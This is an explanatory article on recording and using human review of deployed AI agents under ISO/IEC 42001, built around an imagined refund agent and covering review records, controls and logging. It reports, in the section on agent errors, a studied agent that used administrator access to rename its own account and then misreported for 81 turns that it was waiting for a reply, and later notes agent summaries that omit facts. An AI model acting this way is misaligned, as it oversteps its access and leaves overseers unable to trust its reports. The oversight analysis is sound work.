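# Tracking human review of deployed AI agents and using it to improve them under ISO/IEC 42001

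## Deployed AI agents, human review and management systems

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task in several steps and acts through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database lookup or a payment service. Organisations that deploy agents commonly have people check part of what the agents do and record their verdicts, which the organisation uses to correct the agent. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers how an organisation manages this work: who is responsible for it, what they must write down, how they find out that something has gone wrong and what they then do about it.

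### How an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

An imaginary online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle has stopped working. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and works out what refund, if any, the retailer owes. It then calls the payment tool and writes a reply, whereas a chatbot could only write the reply.

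A chatbot's typical error is a false statement. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press article, describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that make companies pay for the errors. Such statements can cause real harm, but usually only when a person reads and relies on them. An agent's error can cause harm without anyone reading it. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of how agents can change their surroundings, and names "unauthorised or erroneous actions" as a resulting risk.

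An agent also works in steps, and an early mistake can make the final result wrong even if the later steps are done correctly. Suppose the retailer has already refunded part of the kettle's price. If the agent misses this at the lookup, it can carry out every later step correctly and still refund the customer too much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

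The same researchers had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide the work, and mark the earliest fault in each run whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. No human annotator repeated the model's readings, although in 59% of the 88 runs the fault it marked was within one step of the one human labellers had called decisive. The tasks were questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, and no run changed a shared or outside system, so the figures are much better evidence of how errors travel through a run than of how often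 a refund agent would make them.

Errors may carry forward partly because an agent generates each step from text that includes what it has already done. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) measures this with "error token density", the fraction of a run's history taken up by failed actions and the resulting error messages. Across text and vision-language agents, errors were associated with lower success later on. Removing the failed turns from the history improved the agents' success in continuing the task, which suggests that task difficulty doesn't fully explain the association and that the errors left in the history cause some of the decline.

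An agent's error is also harder to undo than an error in a sentence. Restoring the agent to its state before the fault would have sufficed in only 35 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, by their judgment. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring an agent also doesn't recover money it has sent, and the restored agent may make the same payment again. Conventional software guards against duplicate payments by attaching a key to each request and dropping any request that repeats an earlier key. But an agent's model rewrites the request each time, so the new request may differ from the first and its key may not match.

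### What people review, and what the review is for

To check an agent properly, a reviewer needs its trace, which is the stored sequence of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results from one run. Wang and colleagues call this the trajectory and define it as a repeating series of the state of the agent and its surroundings, an action, the result the agent observed and the new state, until the run ends. Only part of the state is observable, so a stored trace holds the actions, the results and whatever else the software recorded. In the kettle example, it would contain the customer's message, the order record, the policy text, the payment call with its amount and the confirmation. A reviewer who saw only the agent's reply to the customer would find it polite and plausible, and would miss the earlier partial refund, which appears in the order record two or three steps back.

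A person can review an agent's action before or after it happens. At an approval gate, the action waits until a person approves, changes or rejects it. In after-the-fact review, a person checks an action the agent has already taken. A gate can stop a wrong payment before the money leaves the account, but the customer has to wait, and someone has to review every case that reaches the gate, including the many that are fine. After-the-fact review delays nobody and lets the organisation choose which cases to check, but by then the payment has gone out. Either kind of review can end in an override, which is a reviewer's decision to reject, change or reverse what the agent did or proposed.

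A gate's effectiveness also depends on how much attention the reviewer pays. MDDI warns that more capable and autonomous agents bring more automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. It connects this bias with systems that have performed reliably in the past, which would include a refund agent that is usually right.

Human review can correct a single error without improving the agent, whether it happens at a gate before the agent acts or after the fact. Suppose a reviewer at a gate rejects a large refund because the agent priced the wrong item. The reviewer corrects the amount and the customer gets the right sum. The next day the agent proposes the same mistake for another customer, because nothing about the agent has changed. For the rejection to improve the agent, the reviewer has to leave a review record (a stored entry of who reviewed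 which output, what they decided and why), and somebody has to read such records together, find the cause and remove it. After-the-fact review has the same limitation if staff only reverse one payment and close the case.

Something flagged a deviation in 29 of the 95 failed runs, and 34 included some response, usually a new plan or another attempt. No response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues also judged which controls could have detected and acted on each fault. They listed human review for 31 runs, but never as the most direct control. These judgements come from reading traces, and nobody reran the agents with a reviewer in place, but they give some reason to treat human review as one part of a larger system for finding and removing faults.

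### What a management-system standard governs

Standards bodies call the larger arrangement a management system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), generally known by its number, 42001, defines one as a "set of interrelated or interacting elements of an organization" for establishing policies and objectives, and processes to achieve those objectives. The elements include the organisation's structure, roles and responsibilities, planning and operation. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI, so it can cover the company that builds a refund agent and the retailer that runs one. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the unmodified text as a European standard.

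*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001, which governs an organisation's processes, from the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to AI systems and to the roles of those who supply and use them. An auditor applying ISO/IEC 42001 to a retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds asks whether the retailer has decided which risks it can accept, whether it checks the agent against that decision, and what it does when the agent falls short. Because the audit does not test the agent itself and each retailer sets its own criteria, two retailers could both conform even if their agents differ a good deal in how accurately they handle refunds.

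ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* divides management system standards (MSS) into Type A, which contain requirements, and Type B, which offer only guidance. An organisation can claim conformity to a standard, or be certified against it, only if it is Type A. ISO/IEC 42001 is Type A, as are ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security).

All three share what ISO calls the harmonized structure, which gives them identical clause numbers and titles, common text and common core definitions. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, headed context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Because of this shared structure, a company with a working quality system can extend its existing procedures for internal audits and for dealing with failures to its AI agents instead of creating separate ones. ISO (2026) launched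 a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026. The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Quality management systems — Requirements* (2026), makes the same division between process and product, describing its requirements as "complementary to requirements for products and services".

### Plan, do, check, act

The shared structure is based on a four-stage cycle of plan, do, check and act, which ISO describes in the introduction to the ISO 9001 draft. Planning means setting objectives, finding the resources to meet them, and identifying risks and opportunities. Doing means carrying out the plan. Checking means monitoring and measuring processes and their results against the policies, objectives and requirements, and reporting the findings. Acting means using those findings to improve performance. An organisation can apply the cycle to a single process or to the whole system. The introduction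 to ISO/IEC 42001 does not set out the cycle, but Dhiman lists it among the features the standard shares with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. The clause titles support this, with planning in clause 6, operation in clause 8, performance evaluation in clause 9 and improvement in clause 10.

Four terms recur at every turn of the cycle, and their definitions are narrower or wider than ordinary usage would suggest.

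A nonconformity is the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". ISO/IEC define a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", so the organisation's own rules count as well as those of the standard. If the retailer has a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid, a single overpayment is a nonconformity. It may not be one if the only relevant rule is a target for the share of correct refunds.

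Corrective action is "action to eliminate the cause(s) of a nonconformity and to prevent recurrence", so getting the money back from one customer does not qualify. Clause 10.2 of the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's identical edition of ISO/IEC 42001, distinguishes stopping one bad action from improving the system. The organisation must first control and correct the nonconformity and deal with its consequences. It must then evaluate whether it needs to remove the cause, which involves determining what the cause was and whether similar cases exist or could arise.

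Documented information is "information required to be controlled and maintained by an organization", together with the medium that holds it. It includes written procedures and records, which ISO/IEC describe as "evidence of results achieved". Traces and review records can both serve as such evidence, provided that the organisation controls them and can retrieve them.

Continual improvement is "recurring activity to enhance performance", where performance means a measurable result of either the AI systems or the management system itself. The organisation carries out this activity, which doesn't depend on the agent learning from experience. An organisation can continually improve an agent whose model never changes by refining its instructions, tools or checks.

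### The refund agent

The retailer's agent handles 20,000 cases a week, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Cases a week | When a person can review them |
|---|---:|---|
| Large refunds | 500 | Before payment, at an approval gate |
| Cases that complaints or automated checks flag | 1,500 | After the agent has acted |
| All others | 18,000 | After the agent has acted |

Staff can review 1,000 of the 20,000 cases each week. Half of those reviews go to large refunds, which must all wait at the gate for a decision. The remaining 500 reviews are too few to cover even the flagged cases among the other 19,500.

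The kettle refund illustrates the whole cycle. In planning, the retailer has ruled that total refunds on an item may not exceed its price, and has set aside staff time to review flagged cases. The kettle cost €60, and the customer got €40 back a week ago because it arrived dented. Now it has stopped working. The agent looks up the order and receives a record showing the €40 refund, but still pays out the full €60, which is too little to trigger the approval gate. That night an automated comparison of refunds with prices flags the order. A reviewer opens the trace, finds the earlier refund in the order record, and notes that the agent should have paid €20. The overpayment breaks the retailer's rule, so it is a nonconformity. The retailer writes off the €40 overpayment and looks for the cause. It finds that the agent's instructions require it to check the returns period but not earlier refunds.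 A search of stored traces turns up other customers with the same overpayment. Engineers change the payment tool so that it blocks any sum above the unrefunded part of the price. They also add the kettle case to the regression set, the stored past cases with agreed right answers that they rerun before releasing each change. Over the following weeks staff check whether overpayments of this kind stop. If they continue, the retailer has misjudged the cause or the remedy and must investigate again.

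## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of human oversight

In the kettle case, a person had to open the trace, judge the payment and write down a verdict. ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause titled "human oversight", and no control with that title in Annex A, which lists measures against risk. ISO/IEC's published contents list confirms this for the clauses and for Annex B, which gives guidance on each control under a matching number. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition, the phrase occurs only in Annex B, in the guidance on seven controls. An organisation therefore has to work out the duty from several parts of the standard.

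Secondary accounts often obscure this. For example, *Spotlight on* (2025), an explainer from Standards Australia, which adopted the text there, includes human oversight in its examples of Annex A controls. Readers can't easily check such statements for free, because ISO/IEC's preview of the text ends in clause 6.1, before the annexes.

### Clauses that apply to everyone

Clauses 4 to 10 bind every organisation that claims conformity, whatever controls it chooses.

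Clause 6.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It must then assess each risk by its possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies and, where applicable, by its realistic likelihood. A separate impact assessment covers only the consequences for individuals and societies, and its results must inform the risk assessment. The retailer loses money only when the refund agent pays too much, but a customer loses when it pays too little or wrongly refuses a refund, so the risk assessment must cover all three errors.

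The organisation then decides how to treat the risks, for instance by requiring approval for large refunds. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains. Staff can review 1,000 of the retailer's 20,000 weekly cases, so these managers must accept the risk in the 19,000 that nobody reviews.

Clause 6.2 requires the organisation to set objectives for its use of AI. It must monitor and document them, and make them measurable "if practicable". It must also plan what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will finish and how it will evaluate the results. For example, a reviewer can check "refunds on an item never exceed its price" more easily than "refunds should be accurate".

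Clause 7.2 requires the organisation to determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, ensure that they have it through education, training or experience, and keep evidence of it. Reviewers fall under this clause because the organisation uses their verdicts to correct the agent. If it trains them, it must evaluate whether the training worked, but it can choose the method. An auditor might accept a quiz on the returns policy as readily as a test with planted errors.

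Review records fall under clauses 8.1 and 9.1, although no clause mentions them by name. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to have enough documented information to be confident that it carried out its processes as planned, and clause 9.1 requires evidence of monitoring results. Under clause 7.5, the organisation must make the records available where people need them, protect them from improper use and loss of integrity, and manage versions, retention and disposal as applicable.

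Clause 8.1 also requires the organisation to set criteria for its operating processes, implement the controls it has chosen and monitor whether they work. An approval gate is such a control, so the organisation must monitor whether it works after installing it. According to a note to the standard's definition of "control", controls may not have their intended effect. Clause 8.1 also covers outside suppliers, which would include a contractor that reviews cases for the retailer.

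Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, when to do so, when to analyse the results, and which methods will "ensure valid results". If the retailer calculates the agent's error rate from reviewers' verdicts, the reviewers are part of its method, so the requirement for valid results arguably extends to how well they judge. However, the clause doesn't mention reviewers, and an auditor could reasonably apply it only to the agent.

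Planned changes (clause 6.3), internal audit and management review (9.2 and 9.3) and corrective action (10.2) complete the cycle.

### "Shall", "should" and the choice of controls

The verb in a provision determines how binding it is. ISO/IEC drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, which an organisation must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, an option the drafters consider particularly suitable without necessarily excluding others. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses possibility or capability.

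Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The European adoption gave national standards bodies until September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but it didn't oblige companies to follow the standard.

Annexes A and B are both "normative", but this does not by itself make their contents compulsory. Under the drafting rules, normative text describes a standard's scope or sets out its provisions, and provisions include recommendations as well as requirements. An annex can therefore be normative even if it consists almost entirely of advice.

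Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to first determine every control it needs to treat its risks. It must then compare these with the 38 controls in Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any it needs, and add its own controls where those aren't enough. Next, it writes a statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the risk assessment didn't find it necessary.

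So the organisation must compare its controls with those in Annex A, but the standard doesn't prescribe the result. Once the organisation has determined that a control is necessary, clause 8.1 requires it to implement that control, and the "shall" in Annex A applies in full. Annex B is less binding, because the organisation must consider the guidance for the controls it needs but can implement a control in another way without justifying that in the statement of applicability. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, gives much the same account. It describes both annexes as normative and says organisations should follow the guidance in Annex B where possible.

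### The controls that bear on review

Eight of the 38 controls bear most directly on people checking an agent's work.

| Control | What the organisation must do if it selects the control |
|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Set up a process for reporting concerns about its own role with respect to an AI system |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation needs, with monitoring, repairs, updates and support as the minimum |
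| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Document a plan for telling users about incidents |
| A.9.2 Processes for responsible use | Define and document those processes |
| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Identify and document objectives to guide responsible use |
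| A.9.4 Intended use | Ensure that people use the system as its intended uses and documentation provide |

Of these, A.6.2.6 is closest to the daily work of review. The measures suggested in its Annex B guidance include the rate at which a system resolves problems or completes tasks. The organisation should consider what values are acceptable for each measure, for example by asking experts and looking at how well the work went without AI. The retailer could compare the agent with the support staff who used to decide refunds. According to the guidance, performance can also change even when a system doesn't learn in use, because the data it receives change. A refund agent might do well until the retailer starts selling furniture, which customers return for different reasons.

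The event logs in A.6.2.8 can supply much of a trace. The guidance mentions the time of each use, the data the system worked on and outputs outside its intended range, but not a reviewer's verdict, so a retailer could log every call to the payment tool and still be unable to show that anyone had looked at any of them.

A.8.3, "external reporting", covers reports of harm that customers and others make to the organisation. Complaints about refunds arrive this way and account for some of the 1,500 cases flagged each week. A.8.4, which is easy to confuse with A.8.3, covers what the organisation tells users when something has gone wrong. Laws and contracts may determine which incidents the organisation must disclose, how soon and to whom.

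A.3.3 concerns the organisation's conduct more than any single output. The guidance recommends options for confidential or anonymous reports, protection from reprisals, and qualified staff with the power to investigate. This reporting channel would be useful to a reviewer who thought managers had set targets too high for anyone to read the traces, but it wouldn't be needed to report the kettle overpayment.

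The considerations under A.9.2 include required approvals and the cost of ongoing monitoring, so a retailer following the guidance would budget for reviewers before deciding to use the agent. A.9.4 can make oversight mandatory. If the agent's supplier states in its documentation that a person must approve every payment above a certain sum, a retailer that has selected A.9.4 would have a nonconformity if it left out that approval.

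### Human reviewers in B.9.3

The standard's most explicit text on human review is in B.9.3, the guidance on objectives for responsible use. It recommends that the organisation determine at which stages of a system's life cycle to include objectives for "meaningful human oversight", and gives six examples of what this can include. The first is "involving human reviewers to check the outputs of the AI system", and the reviewers' role includes "authority to override decisions made by the AI system".

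An organisation that selects A.9.3 *shall* document objectives for responsible use and *should* determine where human oversight belongs. Its oversight *can* include reviewers who check outputs and override them. Under the drafting rules, *can* expresses a possibility, not a recommendation. The organisation must have reviewers, however, if its own risk assessment shows that it needs them to bring a risk down to an acceptable level, because they are then a necessary control under clause 6.1.3.

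A reviewer who can only add a comment to a closed case doesn't match the example in B.9.3, because they have no authority to override the decision. But B.9.3 doesn't specify when the override must be possible, so a reviewer with authority to reverse a refund after the money has gone would match the example.

The other five examples are:

- including human oversight where the system's instructions or other documentation require it;
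- monitoring performance, including the accuracy of outputs;
- reporting concerns about outputs and their impact to the relevant interested parties;
- reporting concerns about changes in the system's ability to produce correct outputs;
- considering whether automated decision-making is appropriate at all.

B.9.3 also recommends that the people who carry out oversight receive training and understand both the system's instructions and their own duties.

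The standard doesn't define "meaningful". ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, says reviewers should have the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge decisions. It gives automation bias and a lack of interpretability as causes of review that isn't meaningful. ISO/IEC 42001 covers knowledge and experience in clause 7.2 and authority in B.9.3, but has no equivalent provision for reviewers' independence. It doesn't mention automation bias either. The closest term is "technology complacency", which Annex C lists among possible sources of risk.

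ISO/IEC is drafting more detailed guidance, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105. The draft reached the enquiry stage on 24 November 2025, and the public in Germany could comment on it until 16 February 2026. Its scope describes it as guidance, so it is unlikely to add requirements to those in 42001.

### Three entries for the refund agent

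The retailer's statement of applicability might include these entries.

| Control | Decision and reason | How the retailer applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included, because the agent can overpay while following all its instructions | A nightly program compares refunds with prices, and staff review 500 cases a week after the agent has acted |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Included, because a customer may be the first to notice a wrongly refused refund | Each reply from the agent explains how to complain, and complaints join the flagged cases |
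| A.9.3 Objectives for responsible use | Included, because a large payment is costly and hard to recover | Every large refund has a person's decision before payment, and reviewers can approve, change or reject it |

The statement needs only the first two columns. The retailer added the third, which makes it easier for an auditor to trace an entry to its supporting records.

The retailer's entry for A.8.3 should read "included" and refer to its existing complaints procedure. The complaints desk predates the retailer's use of AI, but that is not a reason to exclude the control, because the desk is how the retailer treats the risk.

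The objective under A.9.3 is measurable because 500 large refunds a week should produce 500 recorded decisions. But it measures only whether a decision exists, so a reviewer who approved all 500 without opening a trace would still meet it. The retailer could add an objective for how many wrong refunds its reviewers catch, though no provision specifically requires this.

The 500 reviews under A.6.2.6 cover about 2.6% of the 19,500 cases that don't go through the gate. Under clause 6.1, the retailer has to show that its managers have accepted the remaining risk, but it doesn't have to defend the 2.6% figure in the statement of applicability.

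### Matching provisions in NIST's framework

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists outcomes that organisations should aim for. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it has entries specifically on human oversight and on feedback. NIST's crosswalk pairs each outcome with provisions in the final draft of 42001, mostly sections of Annex B. These are the rows closest to human review.

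| NIST outcome | Subject | Provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 3.2 | Roles in human oversight | 7.2, B.3.2, B.4.6, B.5.3, B.6.1.3, B.9.3 |
| Govern 5.2 | Building adjudicated feedback into the system | B.5.4, B.5.5, B.6.1.3, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 |
| Map 2.2 | Documenting how people oversee outputs | B.6.2.7, B.8.2, B.9.3 |
| Map 3.5 | Defining and assessing oversight processes | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2 |
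| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring in production | 9.1, B.6.2.6, B.6.2.8 |
| Measure 3.3 | Letting people report problems and appeal | B.8.2, B.8.3, B.8.4 |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring after deployment, with appeal and override | 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 |
| Manage 4.2 | Building measurable improvement into updates | 9.3.3, B.6.2.4, B.6.2.6 |
| Manage 4.3 | Communicating, tracking and recovering from errors | 9.3.2, B.6.2.6, B.8.5 |

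The numbers in these rows match the published standard, except possibly B.3.2. The crosswalk titles it "Management review inputs", which is the title of clause 9.3.2. In the published standard, B.3.2 covers roles and responsibilities, which fits the row better.

B.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, appears in five of the nine rows, while B.9.3 appears in two. An organisation that looked for human oversight only in B.9.3 would miss most of the guidance that corresponds to NIST's outcomes on feedback.

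The crosswalk matches provisions by subject, so a provision in ISO/IEC 42001 can be weaker than the NIST outcome it is matched with. NIST's framework refers to "adjudicated feedback", meaning feedback that somebody has assessed to settle what it shows. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such step. NIST's framework also includes a way to appeal a system's outcome, whereas the matching guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 covers reporting an adverse impact. A customer of a conforming retailer might therefore be able to report a wrongly refused refund but have no right to a second decision.

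### What the organisation decides for itself

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set the share of outputs that people must review, the maximum error rate, or the number of errors a reviewer must catch. The retailer reviews 5% of its cases, but a competitor that reviewed 1% could also conform if its risk assessment supported that choice.

There are good reasons for leaving these numbers open. The standard's example sectors include health, defence and finance, and a review rate that is ample for kettle refunds could be dangerously low for drug doses. ISO/IEC's drafting rules also favour performance requirements over design requirements, to avoid holding back technical development, and a fixed rate for today's agents might not suit next year's. Davies, in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, thinks that the lack of prescription will suit organisations already developing their own frameworks,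 and that a text tied to no jurisdiction may work well for multinationals. According to the Edinburgh slides, standards become more prescriptive as their field narrows, which suggests that numbers belong in sector-specific standards.

Davies also describes the standard as "light on detail" and of no benefit to organisations that want an all-in-one template. They will still have to do "a lot of legwork", and conforming to the standard doesn't replace complying with the law. A small retailer with no risk specialists is free to choose its own review rate, but it may have to guess.

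A more serious objection is that organisations set their own criteria, so a retailer with a lax error target can meet it more easily than one with a strict target. The drafting rules forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements, yet 42001 relies on "appropriate" training and "necessary" controls. An auditor can verify that the retailer made a decision and recorded its reasons, but it is much harder to verify that the decision was good. The duty to assess consequences for individuals limits this freedom somewhat, because a retailer can't ignore customers who lose money, but it doesn't set a minimum standard.

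Flexibility seems preferable for review rates and error limits, because no single figure could suit every use. The case for it is weaker for reviewer accuracy, because the standard could have required organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch and let them set their own target, much as clause 9.1 does for performance in general. Clause 8.1 does require the retailer to monitor whether its approval gate works, but the retailer could report that the gate is effective because reviewers make 500 decisions a week there, even if they let most of the wrong refunds through.

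## What a record of human review contains

The retailer needs more in each review record than a name and a verdict if it wants to find out whether its reviewers decide correctly and how often the agent makes mistakes in cases that bypass the approval gate. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list the fields of a review record, so the retailer has to design its own. It should start from the questions it expects to ask months later, because staff can rarely fill in missing details afterwards, such as whether a reviewer opened the order record.

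### A record of the kettle refund

The record of the kettle overpayment might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and trace | Case 48213, trace 48213-1, run on 9 November 2026 at 14:12 |
| Versions | Model release of 3 September, instructions 31, payment tool 12, returns policy of 1 October |
| Reason for selection | Flag from the nightly comparison of refunds with prices |
| Probability of selection | 0.2 |
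| What the reviewer saw | The flag, the full trace and the agent's reply to the customer |
| Verdict | Edit |
| Error category | Earlier refund ignored |
| Severity | Medium: €40 overpaid, no loss to the customer |
| Reason | Order record at step 2 shows a €40 refund on 2 November, but the agent paid the full €60 |
| Corrected output | Pay €20 and explain the deduction to the customer |
| Remedy | Retailer wrote off the €40 |
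| Reviewer and time | Reviewer R07, 10 November, 6 minutes |
| Adjudication | Senior reviewer R02 agreed, 11 November |
| Corrective action | No. 19: payment tool blocks any sum above the unrefunded part of the price |

Software can fill in the first five rows, as well as the reviewer's number and the time. The reviewer enters the verdict, category, severity, reason and corrected output, and other staff add the rest later. This saves reviewers' time, which is scarce. At 1,000 reviews a week, one extra minute of form-filling per case adds nearly 17 hours to the retailer's weekly work.

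### What each field makes possible

The record needs both the case number, which links to the customer's order and any complaint, and the trace identifier, which links to a single run. A customer who writes again may set off a second run in the same case, so without the trace identifier a reader can't tell which run the reviewer meant by "step 2". The stored trace also preserves the order record as the agent received it. The live order record now shows refunds of €40 and €60, so an engineer who reran the case against the live database would be testing a different problem.

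The version entries let the retailer compare error rates before and after a change. Dates are less reliable for this because engineers often try a new version on part of the traffic, so two versions run on the same day. The returns policy also belongs in this field because it is part of the agent's knowledge base (the documents it looks things up in). If the retailer shortens the returns period in December, a later reader of the record needs to be able to see that an agent that applied the October policy in November was right.

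The two selection fields are easy to leave out, and without them the retailer can't estimate the agent's error rate. Suppose it spends 300 of its 500 after-the-fact reviews on the 1,500 flagged cases and 200 on the other 18,000, choosing at random within each group. A flagged case then has a probability of 0.2 of being reviewed, and any other case has a probability of 1 in 90. If reviewers find 60 errors in the first group and 4 in the second, they have found errors in 12.8% of the cases they read. But each flagged case stands for 5 cases and each of the others for 90, so the estimate for all 19,500 cases is

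60 × 5 + 4 × 90 = 660 errors, or about 3.4%.

A retailer that kept only the verdicts would report a figure nearly four times too high. The figure would also rise whenever engineers improved the nightly check, even if the agent stayed the same. Large refunds have a probability of 1 of being reviewed, because all of them go through the gate. When a reviewer picks a case out of curiosity, the probability should be recorded as unknown so that analysts can leave the case out of the estimate.

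Two reviewers may disagree about a case because one saw the order record and the other saw only the agent's reply. Recording what was on the screen helps the retailer tell a careless reviewer from a badly designed review page. Software can log which parts of a trace a reviewer opened, but not whether they read them. The field should also include any flag shown to the reviewer. A reviewer who knows the nightly check flagged a possible overpayment will look for one, so their agreement with the flag is weaker evidence than the same verdict from somebody who hadn't seen it.

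The verdict takes one of four values. "Accept" means the agent's output was right, "edit" means a detail was wrong, and "reject" means the agent shouldn't have taken the action at all. A reviewer chooses "escalate" when they can't decide the case or lack the authority to. Without that option, they would have to guess in cases the returns policy doesn't cover, and the retailer wouldn't learn that its policy had a gap. Acceptances also need to be recorded, because otherwise a case that passed review looks the same as one nobody opened.

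The remedy has its own row because it can differ from the verdict. The reviewer decided that €20 was the right sum, but the retailer did not reverse the €60 payment, so a log of reversed payments would leave out the kettle case.

Category and severity are also better recorded separately. Staff can count errors by category and use severity to help decide which kind to deal with first. Severity has to include the customer's losses, because every wrongly refused refund would score zero if the retailer counted only its own.

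"Earlier refund ignored" could describe an agent that never considered earlier refunds, or one that noticed the €40 and thought it was for another item. These errors need different fixes, and the written reason helps an investigator tell them apart by pointing to the step where the agent first went wrong. The reviewer doesn't have to diagnose the cause. In the kettle case, the reviewer saw that the agent had ignored a refund, and only the later investigation found the gap in the agent's instructions.

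Engineers can use the corrected output to build a case for the regression set. If the reviewer recorded only "reject", they would know that €60 was wrong but not what the agent should pay instead. The corrected output has to include the action as well as the wording, because a polite explanation of the deduction doesn't help if the payment tool still sends €60.

The reviewer's number lets the organization find R07's other verdicts if some of them turn out to be unreliable, and assign a second review to someone else. The time taken is a rougher guide to how carefully the reviewer worked. If the 500 gate decisions took ten seconds each, reviewers spent about 83 minutes on them in the whole week and can't have read many traces. A long time proves much less, since R07 may have spent four of those six minutes on something else.

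The record should keep both the first reviewer's verdict and the adjudicator's. If R02 had disagreed with R07 and overwritten the entry, the retailer would have the right answer for the regression set but no evidence that R07 got the case wrong.

The last field links the error to the corrective action taken in response. Without it, an auditor would find an overpayment and a later change to the payment tool, but no evidence that one led to the other. Staff can also use the link to find every case behind corrective action 19 and look for similar cases after the change. Not every error needs corrective action, so the entry can be "none, because" followed by a reason, while a blank means that nobody has decided yet.

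### Why the record points to the trace

Many agents end a run with a short account of what they did, which takes much less time to read than the trace. For the kettle, the account might be "The item is faulty and within the returns period, so I refunded €60." That is true, but it leaves out the earlier €40.

Omissions like this one are harder to notice than false statements, which a reviewer can check against the order record. The agent that Wang and colleagues describe reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer, but its stored actions show that it had asked the wrong colleague. The retailer could instruct its agent to mention earlier refunds in its accounts, but would have to compare those accounts with traces to find out whether the instruction had worked.

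Tool results in a trace are better evidence than text written by the agent's model. For example, the payment service returns a confirmation with an amount, and the model has no part in writing it. The model's own text, including any explanation of its reasoning, can have the same gaps as its final account. A reviewer can still use the final account to navigate a long trace, as long as the record shows whether they then opened the tool calls and results.

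### The draft logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970

The event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001 gives little detail about what a log should contain. A separate standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), will go further, but ISO and IEC appear not to have published it by early December 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just reached its final draft, which still has to pass a confirmation vote. It isn't in the list of standards that ISO (2026) published in July, and the StandICT repository still listed it as a final draft in December (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the German version it lists is also a final draft. The details below come from the November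 2025 draft and may change.

The draft divides the events that trigger logging into three kinds:

- Operation covers software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring covers signs of attack or unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, a change in how well a model performs over time.
- Human oversight covers interventions by users or operators, according to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association.

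The kettle case would produce entries of all three kinds: the customer's request and the payment, the nightly flag, and the reviewer's correction. Logging functions must let people trace connections between entries where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. In the sample record, the case and trace identifiers link the entries.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, its source, a code for the type of event, the content and a severity level. The draft gives "user override event" as an example of a type and allows people to create entries by hand, so a review record could itself be a log entry. But a reviewer who accepts an agent's work after the fact changes nothing, and the acceptance may not count as an intervention. A retailer that logged only interventions would have no record of the cases its reviewers found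 to be correct.

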